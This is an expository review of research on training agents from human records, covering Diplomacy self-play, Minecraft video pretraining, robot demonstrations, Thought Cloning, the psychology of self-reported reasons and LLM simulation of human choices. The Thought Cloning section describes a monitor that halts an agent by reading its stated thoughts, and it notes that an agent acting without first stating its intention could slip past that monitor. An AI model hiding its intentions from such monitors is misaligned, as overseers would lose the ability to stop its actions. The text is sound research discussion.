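In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all reveal their orders at once. Players need each other's help to make progress, and one unit's support for another counts only if it exactly matches the other unit's order. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

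Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. It easily beat top human players in a two-player version of the game. One DORA then played against six copies of SearchBot in seven-player games. SearchBot, introduced in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), starts from a policy that imitates human games and improves on it by search. It had ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on a Diplomacy website. DORA scored 11.0 per cent, below the equal share of 14.3 per cent, but one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 per cent.

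DORA played well among copies of itself but was mediocre among agents that played like people. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the many conventions that can work. If two players want to attack a third, either can attack while the other supports, but they have to agree on who does which. Self-play settles on one set of conventions, which need not be the human ones. Two DORAs trained from different random starting points also failed to cooperate, each scoring between 3 and 8 per cent among six copies of the other. A two-player game with a winner and a loser doesn't have this problem, because an optimal strategy holds up against any opponent.

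Jacob and colleagues repaired it by making the search pay a price for departing from human play. Their method, piKL, first trains a policy τ on human games by behavioural cloning. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the expected value of playing π, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ and is zero when they are the same. The number λ sets how much the difference matters. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy is

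π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/λ)

where τ(*a*) is how often people play the move *a* and *u*(*a*) is its value. The symbol ∝ means that we divide the results by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people play a familiar move 80 per cent of the time and a rarer one 20 per cent of the time, and the moves have values of 0 and 1 respectively. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54, which gives probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. With λ = 0.25, the second weight becomes 0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.9, and the probabilities are about 0.07 and 0.93. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.72. If people never play a move, its τ is zero, so the agent never plays it either, however good it is. This protects the agent from strange conventions but also stops it from discovering entirely new moves.

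In the real game, the value of a move depends on what the other six players do, so piKL repeats the calculation many times while every player's policy adjusts to the others. Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 human games and in 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders better than unrestricted search did and scored about 5 per cent more, so a slight preference for human moves was useful even when the only goal was to win.

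Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then built the same penalty into self-play training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their agent, Diplodocus, models other players as staying close to human habits to varying degrees, and uses a small λ for its own moves. They ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six people. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. But three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

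Without the penalty, the agents' moves became less human as self-play training went on, even when it began with networks that had learned from human games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) addresses this the same way, by comparing the agent throughout training with one fixed policy cloned from human play.

Workplace tasks often resemble Diplomacy more than Go in this respect. If the courier expects claims in a certain form and colleagues expect certain notes on a case, an agent that invents its own efficient procedure may fail because nobody else follows it.

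### Minecraft: reaching the first reward

Human records can also help when trial and error alone would take too long to succeed even once. In the building game Minecraft, collecting a single log requires holding the attack button for 60 consecutive actions while facing a tree. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, estimated that a simple random policy has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or roughly one in a billion billion. They found that reinforcement learning from scratch could hardly learn to collect logs, let alone use them.

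The web has plenty of videos of people playing Minecraft, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting what a player will do next because the later frames show the result. The model identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy. Baker and colleagues then used it to label about 70,000 hours of video and trained an agent on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning. The agent therefore learned from human demonstrations whose action labels came mostly from a model. Developers of computer-use agents have since tried similar methods on screen recordings.

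The cloned agent could collect logs, cut them into planks and make a crafting table, which takes a proficient person about 50 seconds. But it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. After further cloning on recordings of the first few minutes of play, it could also make stone tools. Reinforcement learning starting from the cloned agent produced an agent that could make diamond tools, which takes a proficient person over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

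The human videos were therefore essential, even though the agent that learned from them played poorly. They taught it to act sensibly enough to earn some rewards, which reinforcement learning could then build on. AlphaGo Zero didn't need this help because self-play gave it wins from the start. A human record probably improves task success most when an untrained agent would almost never succeed by chance. A modern language model can already do many office tasks, if imperfectly, so it may gain much less from such a record than the Minecraft agent did.

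Baker and colleagues also found that a model's agreement with recordings poorly predicted how well it played. After seven passes through the training data, the model began to get worse at predicting the contractors' actions, but its performance in the game did not notably decline. They suggest that the contractors may have played differently from the people in the videos.

### Robot arms: whose demonstrations to use

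Maia's training data came from players of known strength, but a set of workplace traces may mix good and bad workers with no labels to tell them apart. In robot experiments, Mandlekar and colleagues found that adding the worst operators' demonstrations to the best operators' demonstrations hurt plain behavioural cloning but helped the version with a memory of recent steps. They also trained both versions separately on each of three skill groups, each a pair of operators with 100 demonstrations per task between them. The table gives the success rates.

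| Demonstrators | Moving a can, plain | Moving a can, with memory | Placing a nut on a rod, plain | Placing a nut on a rod, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worst | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two middling | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two best | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |

Memory nearly made up for poor demonstrators on the can task but not on the nut task, which needs more precision. On the nut task, adding the middling pair's demonstrations to the best pair's raised the success rate of the version with memory to 74.0 per cent, about as much as adding the worst pair's did. The same addition slightly lowered plain cloning's success rate, to 56.7 per cent. The value of a weak demonstrator's record therefore depends partly on the learner.

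Offline reinforcement learning might help with uneven demonstrators, because it trains on recorded attempts together with their scores and should favour the actions that led to success. One such method, BCQ, beat plain cloning on recordings of partly trained programs lifting a cube, succeeding 91.3 per cent of the time against 65.3 per cent. It did worse than cloning on human demonstrations of the nut task, succeeding 50.0 per cent of the time with a single skilled operator's recordings (29 percentage points below cloning) and 14.0 per cent with those of all six operators (39 points below). Mandlekar and colleagues don't establish why, but they note that people may act on more than what is currently in view, including their own earlier actions. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), a newer offline method, is tested on the same six-operator recordings.

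All these success rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each agent in the simulator at many points during training and reported its best result. Choosing the version with the lowest error on held-out recordings gave worse results, but a company that can't safely test dozens of versions on live refunds would have to use a method like this.

### Thought Cloning: training on thoughts as well as actions

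*Thought Cloning* tested whether an agent learns more from demonstrations if each action comes with the thought behind it. Both the thoughts and the actions were synthetic. A hand-coded program generated the actions by completing missions in mazes of locked rooms, such as picking up one object and putting it next to another. Fixed rules turned the program's internal state at each step into a thought such as "open red door to explore". The researchers produced a million demonstrations and added some random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real recordings.

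The agent has one component that writes a thought and another that chooses an action after reading it. Training minimises the sum, over all steps *t*, of

−2 log p(thought*ₜ* | mission, observations so far, earlier thoughts) − log p(action*ₜ* | mission, observations so far, thought*ₜ*)

This is the same logarithmic loss, applied to the demonstrator's thoughts as well as actions. The factor of 2 gives the thoughts more weight. Early in training, the action component takes the demonstrator's thoughts as input, but by the end it takes only the agent's own.

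This gradual change mattered. In an earlier version, the action component always read the demonstrator's correct thoughts during training, so it never practised recovering from a wrong one. When that agent had to write its own thoughts, it sometimes got one wrong and then kept switching between wrong plans. The van that had never seen the verge had the same problem, and an agent trained on expert workers' reasons could have it too.

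The final version learned faster than behavioural cloning and solved more new mazes. It also beat an agent with almost the same architecture and as many parameters that had trained only on the actions, so the gain didn't come just from a larger network. The researchers then tested it on missions that were longer or more complicated than most of those in training, and its advantage over behavioural cloning grew as the missions became less familiar. This agrees with the theory's prediction that reasons help most in unfamiliar cases. The agent did almost perfectly even on the hardest missions when given the solver's own thoughts, so its main weakness was in deciding what to think rather than in carrying out a correct plan.

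Because the agent writes its thought before it acts, software can read the thought and stop the agent in time. The researchers tested this with rules against touching anything red, picking up a ball, and picking up the mission's target object. The third rule is the hardest test because the agent has learned to pick up that object. Under each rule, stopping the agent when its thoughts included a forbidden action prevented almost all violations without retraining.

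These results depend on thoughts that were guaranteed to be accurate, because each sentence described the state that produced the solver's next action. The researchers hope to replace these thoughts with narration from online videos, using the Minecraft method to recover the actions. They expect to have to filter out remarks such as requests to subscribe to a channel. A harder problem is that a player may chop down a tree while talking about something else, or explain the choice only afterwards. An agent that learned from such a player might also act without first stating its intention, and a monitor that reads its thoughts could not then stop the action in time.

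## Laboratory studies of how well people report their own reasons

A person's stated reasons aren't guaranteed to be accurate, unlike the program's thoughts in the Thought Cloning experiment. When the clerk writes "courier's fault" beside an approved refund, that may be why the clerk approved it, or it may just be a reason that sounds sensible. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how to tell which is true, and much of their disagreement stems from differences in what they asked people and when.

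### The stockings on the right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, in what looked like a consumer survey. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

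Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but they suggested that shoppers habitually hold off choosing until they have seen everything. If so, the result is weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems. A shopper who works along the table may truthfully report that the last pair seemed best, but can't report that a different pair would have seemed best in that position, because each shopper saw only one arrangement.

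A similar doubt applies to another of their experiments, in which students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon". Memorising the pairs doubled the share who later gave a related answer, such as Tide when asked to name a detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs unprompted, and instead gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the related answer would have given it anyway, and for them such a reason may well be correct.

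Nisbett and Wilson argue more broadly that people who are asked why they did something judge what would plausibly cause such an action, as an outsider would, rather than consulting a memory of the process. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long job application that varied in five respects, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed the influences from one-line descriptions. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly.

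Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is useful for decision traces because a model that synthesises reasons is also an outsider. If a clerk's reasons are no more accurate than the model's, there is little point in collecting them.

The experiment only weakly supports the claim that people generally fail this standard. Each correlation compares five average reports with five average effects, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value between about −0.85 and 0.91. Averaging also hides individual differences. If the spilled coffee put one reader off and charmed another, both could report this correctly and the average effect would still be close to zero. Nisbett and Wilson also say that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions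 about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

The stocking experiment shows that some shoppers gave incomplete explanations, but it does not identify which shoppers did. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) remarks that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme has continued it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues had already found a way to detect when an individual gives a false reason.

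In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these cases, the experimenter used sleight of hand and a hidden second card to give them the rejected face instead.

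Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the rate was no more than 26 per cent. Similar-looking faces didn't make the swap harder to notice. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then they immediately noticed no more than 27 per cent of swaps between dissimilar faces. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had missed the swaps, rather than being afraid to mention them.

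Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons must have been false, such as liking a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others must have come from the original choice, because they didn't fit the photograph the participant was holding. Many were too general to classify. Independent raters who didn't know which trials were swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between reasons for swapped and unswapped choices.

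A confident, detailed reason may therefore be false. This doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons, because the choices had no consequences and the photograph was strong but misleading evidence of what the participant had chosen. But software that collects reasons could mislead people in the same way. If it logs a clerk's click wrongly, then displays the wrong action and asks for an explanation, the clerk may give a fluent reason for something they never did.

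### When a think-aloud report is good evidence

Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson with a model of how people produce reports. In their model, people hold what they are paying attention to in short-term memory, and can report it at the time or shortly afterwards. They can't report anything that never reached short-term memory, such as how they recognised a face, or steps that long practice has made automatic. If an experimenter asks about these anyway, people have to infer an answer.

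By this account, many of the questions in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were bound to make people infer their reasons rather than remember them. Some questions came too late for people to remember their thoughts. Others asked people why they had behaved differently from a group they had never seen, which no memory of their own thoughts could tell them. Still others included background, such as "I noticed that you took more shock than average," that let people answer without remembering anything. The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because Nisbett and Wilson accept that people might report accurately if an experimenter coached them to pay attention to their thinking and then interrupted them mid-thought. They claim only that people can't accurately answer questions about causes after responding, even seconds later.

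Reports collected during a task agree closely with behaviour in some experiments. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting study by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated their rule on each trial, then put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But this is an easy case, because people were sorting by a rule they had just put into words, whereas a clerk who feels that a photograph looks faked may have no rule to state.

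Even accurate reports can leave things out. In an experiment by Wilson that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned to sort items into categories and wrote down the rules they were using. A week later, they sorted the items again from their own notes, and strangers sorted them from the same notes. The original participants now agreed more with the strangers than with their own earlier sorting, so they had evidently known something they hadn't written down. The differences were small, but the result suggests that written rules distilled from traces may also omit some of what people know. People also tend to fall silent when a task is hard, so a think-aloud report may have gaps at the most difficult decisions.

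Talking may also change how people decide. A meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) found, as Wurgaft and colleagues note, no evidence that prompting people to think aloud changes their behaviour. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change their performance, and tended to improve it, so the resulting record shows someone working differently from usual. Even when the average effect of talking is close to zero, it can impair performance on particular tasks, such as recognising faces.

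Wurgaft and colleagues checked for such effects in their arithmetic game. They assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to play without being told to talk. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49 per cent and the other group 53 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer on average. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing their methods much. But with only 60 people in the comparison group, the experiment can't rule out modest harm to accuracy.

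In the same experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 trials, nearly a fifth, because the recording contained nothing relevant to the task. They used a language model to turn the remaining transcripts into diagrams of the steps each person had considered. The coding cost $74 and took less than two hours, compared with an estimated 816 hours by hand. The model's coding matched that of two human coders less closely than theirs matched each other's, so some errors in a large archive of coded thoughts will come from the coding rather than from the people.

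### Whether think-aloud reports help predict choices

A person's report can match their behaviour without improving predictions of it. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reports improve predictions, using data from 72 people who talked through each of 19 choices between risky options before making it. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote short programs to predict each person's choices from the options. In one condition it saw only the person's choices, and in the other it also saw what the person had said. The finished programs did not take the person's words as input, so the words could help only by suggesting a better program.

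For each person and condition, the researchers ran the procedure ten times and kept the program that did best on ten held-out choices. They scored programs by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. Think-aloud data improved the score for 59.7 per cent of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

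The same held-out choices guided the search and selected the winning program, so the scores would probably be worse on new choices. This problem affects both conditions and doesn't explain the difference between them. More seriously, nobody gave the model another person's think-aloud report for comparison. Any talk about gambles might have prompted it to write better programs, even if the talk revealed nothing about the particular person.

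Xie and colleagues also sorted the winning programs into three main families. One family combines each option's gains, losses and probabilities before comparing options. Another works out a value for each option and compares the values directly, and the third applies if-then rules. Adding the think-aloud data moved 69.4 per cent of people to a different family. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that think-aloud data reveals mechanisms that choices alone can't.

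But the model might also have switched families if it had been run again on the same choices, and the study doesn't report that comparison. If the three families were equally common and the model picked between them at random, two runs would disagree 66.7 per cent of the time. The families may not have been equally common, which would lower this figure, but 69.4 per cent is hard to interpret without a rerun. The improved prediction is better evidence that think-aloud reports contain useful information.

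### What expert tutors leave out

Experts should be especially prone to leaving things out, because practice makes their decisions automatic. Know-how that people use but struggle to put into words is called tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could recover experts' tacit knowledge from what they do.

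Cho and colleagues used conversations in which young pupils made mistakes in mathematics, along with the replies expert tutors said they would have given. In interviews for an earlier study, four expert tutors had helped to produce a three-step account of how they decide what to say. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with replies by novices and experts, and asked it to write out the experts' decision steps. GPT-4o then answered new pupils' mistakes using either the steps it had written out or those from the interviews, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were.

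Replies based on the model's steps scored 0.25 points higher on average. Most of the gain came from sounding more caring (0.45 points), and the 0.17-point difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested the guidance in an experiment with 456 novice tutors in five groups. The model's steps brought novices' scores 0.52 points closer to the experts' than the interview-based steps did. Again, the novices' replies were more caring but not significantly more useful.

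The likely explanation is that the model's steps have the tutor start by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview-based account lists encouragement as one of many options. The experts may have known that encouragement matters, but the format of the account may have obscured it.

The scores also don't measure how experts decide. Without guidance, GPT-4o's replies scored only about 0.04 points below the experts' own, and with the model-written steps they scored 0.68 points above. Steps that lead to higher-scoring replies than the experts' may be good advice, but they aren't necessarily a faithful account of what the experts do. General tips from a college website did about as well overall as the model-written steps, although they produced less useful replies.

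Experienced human tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's overall scores (rank correlation 0.71), but less with its usefulness scores (0.54). The main results held with two newer Claude models, but with the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the interview-based steps did better than the model's own. The study therefore supports using a capable model to turn traces into advice, but doesn't show that the model understands experts better than they understand themselves.

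### Models that imitate thinking aloud

A model could also write the spoken thoughts itself, without an expert. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce a student's next thought. They compared its output with 630 utterances from ten students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The model received either the previous utterance alone or that utterance plus the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

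The model wrote much longer and tidier thoughts than the students. After a student said only "Two atoms", it produced a complete step-by-step solution. Its thoughts followed from the preceding material far more closely than the students' own next thoughts did, and the extra context doubled this gap. The students got about 36 per cent of steps right, but the model overestimated their chance of success at 69 per cent on average, or 83 per cent with the extra context. Its predictions barely distinguished the steps a student would get right from the ones they would get wrong.

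These results come from one small group of students and an older model with deliberately simple instructions, so a newer model or one fine-tuned on real think-aloud reports might do better. Borchers and colleagues also didn't measure how similar two students' thoughts would be at the same step, so it's hard to judge the low similarity between the model's words and the students'. The excessive tidiness of the model's words is still a concern for datasets of shopping or other behaviour that include synthesised reasons, because an agent trained on them could learn to sound more decisive than the people whose actions it copies.

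### Predicting, giving a reason and explaining

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers often confuse predicting what someone will choose, writing a plausible reason for the choice, and explaining what produced it. Accurate predictions support a claim that a model can do the first, and readers' judgements of plausibility support a claim that it can do the second. A claim that it has explained the choice needs further evidence, because a model could predict a choice from one set of cues and then write a convincing reason that cites different ones.

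Wang asks researchers who claim to have an explanation to state what it explains, rule out simpler systems that merely produce plausible explanations, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the people and tasks they tested. Suppose a model attributes someone's rejection of a gamble to loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A general dislike of risk might predict the same choice. To distinguish the two, a researcher could describe the same outcomes as gains instead of losses and see whether the choice changes as loss aversion predicts.

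The same test works for the clerk, who claims not to check the refund history for requests below £50. If most of these small requests come from regular customers, whom the clerk trusts, past records would fit two explanations equally well: the clerk skips the check because of the amount, or because of trust in the customer. Sending the clerk some small requests from new customers would separate the two. If the clerk starts checking the history, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, even if the clerk gave it sincerely.

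One objection is that human reasons are unreliable too, so it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Wang replies that this is a reason for caution about both. Choice blindness studies support this reply, because participants gave plausible reasons for choices they hadn't made, and those reasons can't have explained the choices. A stronger objection is that Wang's distinction between prediction and explanation isn't very sharp, since the tests Wang recommends are mostly predictions too, about what happens when someone changes the situation. But these are the predictions that matter when an agent has to handle cases unlike those in its records, and a good score on familiar cases doesn't guarantee that they will be right.

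Xie and colleagues' results meet the standard for prediction and suggest possible mechanisms, but nobody has yet changed the gambles to test those mechanisms. Prediction may be enough for someone who only wants to forecast next month's refunds under the same rules. Someone who wants an agent to do the job well may not need a true explanation either, because telling novice tutors to begin with praise could improve their replies even if no expert tutor ever had that rule in mind.

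## Experiments that show a model what people did, without reasons

The simplest way to make an agent act more like people is to show it what people did. Several recent experiments have tested this with records that omit people's reasons, so any improvement must come from the actions and the situations in which people took them.

### Setting prices and ordering newspapers

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared language models with people in two business games. In the auction game, each player sells one item per round for 60 rounds. The player learns whether there are 1, 4, 7 or 10 computerised bidders, then sets a reserve price, the lowest they will accept, between 0 and 100. If no bidder will pay that much, the player earns nothing. Otherwise the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater.

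In the newsvendor game, each player orders newspapers before learning the day's demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If a paper costs *c* and sells for *p*, the most profitable order is the quantity that covers demand with probability (*p* − *c*)/*p*. For a paper that costs 4 and sells for 10, that probability is 60 per cent, so the most profitable order is 180 papers.

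In the experiment, the models first played without guidance, then with an instruction to seek or avoid risk. Finally, GPT-4o received the first half of one participant's game and had to continue as that person would. The table gives its results.

| | Mean price (standard deviation) | Entropy | Distance from people | Mean order (standard deviation) | Entropy | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
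| People | 27.3 (23.2) | 5.08 | | 163.8 (61.3) | 4.56 | |
| No guidance | 16.1 (11.7) | 1.43 | 0.41 | 158.4 (20.6) | 1.71 | 0.30 |
| Told to avoid risk | 20.7 (7.3) | 1.67 | 0.42 | 140.6 (25.6) | 3.05 | 0.37 |
| Told to seek risk | 81.6 (15.0) | 2.96 | 0.84 | 275.4 (11.9) | 1.89 | 0.88 |
| Shown half a person's game | 27.1 (21.9) | 4.62 | 0.05 | 159.3 (43.9) | 3.86 | 0.11 |

The distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap at any price between the share of human choices at or below that price and the model's share. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Entropy measures variety in bits. In the auction, people's 5.08 bits are equivalent to an even choice among about 34 prices, while GPT-4o's 1.43 bits without guidance are equivalent to fewer than three.

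The human record brought GPT-4o much closer to people than either instruction did. When told to seek risk, GPT-4o set prices so high that it sold the item in only 8 per cent of rounds. Such an instruction doesn't specify how much risk to take, whereas thirty rounds of someone's prices show how much that person took. People also raised their average price from about 16 with one bidder to nearly 40 with ten. The models without guidance stopped raising theirs after four bidders, but GPT-4o with the record kept raising its prices as people did.

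Feng and colleagues' description of the models' default behaviour as rational and profit-maximising is only partly right. In theory the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders, so the models' flat prices above four bidders fit the theory better than people's rising ones. But the models' prices were too low. Under the bidder distribution in the printed instructions, a reserve price *r* with one bidder earns *r* × (1 − (*r*/100)^(1/3)) on average, which is highest at *r* = 100 × (3/4)³, or about 42. The three models averaged between 16 and 23, and GPT-4o asked for only about 2 when there was one bidder. GPT-4o was more consistent than people, but its average profit per round was almost the same, at 33.0 compared with 32.8.

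Even with the human record, GPT-4o's choices were less varied than people's, and Feng and colleagues conclude that models lack people's variability from round to round. The entropy figures in the table don't quite measure this, because entropy ignores the order of the choices. An earlier version of their paper calculated entropy for each seller separately, which is better evidence. About three-quarters of people had an entropy above 2 bits, while models without guidance rarely exceeded 1.2. Imitation roughly doubled the models' variety, but it never matched that of the most varied people.

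The earlier version also gives a distance of 0.31 after imitation, compared with 0.05 in the published one, probably because the earlier figure compares each simulated seller with the person it imitated, while the later one compares the whole groups. Two samples of 30 prices from the same distribution would differ by about 0.2 on average, so 0.31 is a closer match than it seems. Still, a good match to the group doesn't guarantee a good match to each person, and in one example GPT-4o missed a participant's sudden change of strategy. GPT-4o also wrote all its remaining prices in one reply, so the experiment doesn't test how it would respond to the results of its own choices.

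### Predicting what a phone user does next

Everyday phone use allows far more actions than an auction. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used four weeks of screenshots from 20 people's phones, covering 1,837 hours of use. A vision-language model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, such as opening an app or scrolling through a page. The task was to predict a user's next 8 actions from their last 16. A second model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the user did.

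The LongNAP system is built on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model. It writes a thought about what the user is doing and uses that thought to search its notes on the user's past behaviour. Then it writes a second thought and predicts the user's actions. In training, it makes four attempts at each prediction, and reinforcement learning favours the attempts that Gemini scores highest. The system saves the thought behind the best attempt as a new note. People supplied only the actions, and the model wrote all the reasoning.

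Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP on each user's first two weeks and tested it on the fourth.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted with recent actions | 0.18 |
| Qwen, also given similar past actions | 0.20 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on the user's actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini, prompted with recent actions | 0.26 |
| Gemini, also given similar past actions | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

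About 17 per cent of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means the main actions were right but some details or their order were wrong. Among its most confident predictions, 26 per cent did. Ordinary fine-tuning (behavioural cloning) barely improved on prompting the same model.

LongNAP's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Gemini provided both its training rewards and the final scores. The fine-tuned model wasn't trained on Gemini's rewards. But when two of the researchers judged the predictions, they preferred LongNAP's in 79 per cent of its comparisons, while the next-best method won 59 per cent of its comparisons. The descriptions of what users did are also imprecise. In a separate test on computer recordings, descriptions made without click and keystroke data, which the phone records also lacked, scored only about 0.60 against descriptions written by people.

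In tests on five users, removing the thoughts lowered LongNAP's score from 0.38 to 0.30, and removing the search lowered it to 0.32. The thoughts evidently help with prediction, but Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether the thoughts accurately explain why users acted. A version trained on ten other people averaged only 0.26 on the same five users, so much of the benefit came from each person's own record.

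Shaikh and colleagues also built a simple assistant that carries out the predicted actions. They point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want help procrastinating, however accurate the assistant's predictions are.

### Simulated customers and real purchases

Companies also use models to play customers when they test sales agents. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these, 793 ended in a payment.

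Chen sampled 374 conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers, and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, Claude received the conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A model then rated both the real and the simulated message on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Both messages followed the same conversation, so differences in what the sales agent had said could not explain any difference between their ratings.

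The simulated messages were 0.09 steps too close to a purchase for parents who eventually paid, and 0.40 steps too close for those who never did. Among parents who never paid, 25.1 per cent of real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones, and 21.9 per cent of real messages considered it, compared with 40.1 per cent of simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked the price. After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of simulated messages considered the purchase, compared with 45 per cent of real ones. These errors could badly mislead a company that tests sales tactics on simulated customers.

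Chen then prompted the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. Its error for non-buyers fell to 0.10 steps, but its messages for buyers were 0.19 steps too far from a purchase. The gap between the two groups was still about 0.3 steps. Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem because the simulator can't identify who should lose interest.

However, even a perfect simulator would have such a gap, because the conversation doesn't reveal who will buy. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations. One has privately lost interest and writes a message that rates 0, while the other writes one that rates 2 and later pays. The best possible simulator would write each kind of message half the time and average 1, which is one step too high for the non-buyer and one too low for the buyer. The parent has information that the simulator lacks, namely their own level of interest,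 although Chen argues that the simulator lacks nothing because it is given the same conversation.

The errors after the instruction have this pattern. Weighted by the real share of buyers, 28 per cent, they average only about 0.02 steps, compared with 0.31 before the instruction. The original simulator was clearly biased towards buying, but a simple instruction may have removed most of that bias on this scale. The remaining gap could be due to information the simulator didn't have. The test also can't measure how often customers leave without replying, because Chen compared messages only at points where the real parent had replied.

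### Describing a person or showing their choices

Chen's simulator received a profile of each parent. Many simulations use such descriptions, called personas, instead of a record of what the person did. In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of information on 522 Koreans in their thirties. The participants had said whether they would go to a concert and an art exhibition, and what they would pay if they could name their own price. Each model received a person's answers to 65 questions about their background, tastes and upbringing, then predicted these choices. The model's earlier predictions stayed in the conversation in one condition, while in the other the researchers replaced them with the person's real answers.

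The real answers helped considerably with prices. Qwen2.5's rate of exact matches rose from 10 to 34 per cent for the concert and from 4 to 24 per cent for the exhibition, and two other models also improved. Some of this gain may come from consistency, because knowing that someone refused the full price already rules out many answers. Rewriting the persona as a life story, or adding answers from three similar people, lowered the share of people for whom a model got every answer right, which was below 5 per cent in every condition.

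The real answers also made the models' prices cluster more tightly, although people's prices varied widely. As with the clerk's blurred photographs, matching individual choices conflicted with matching their distribution. Choi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer each time, which favours matches over variety.

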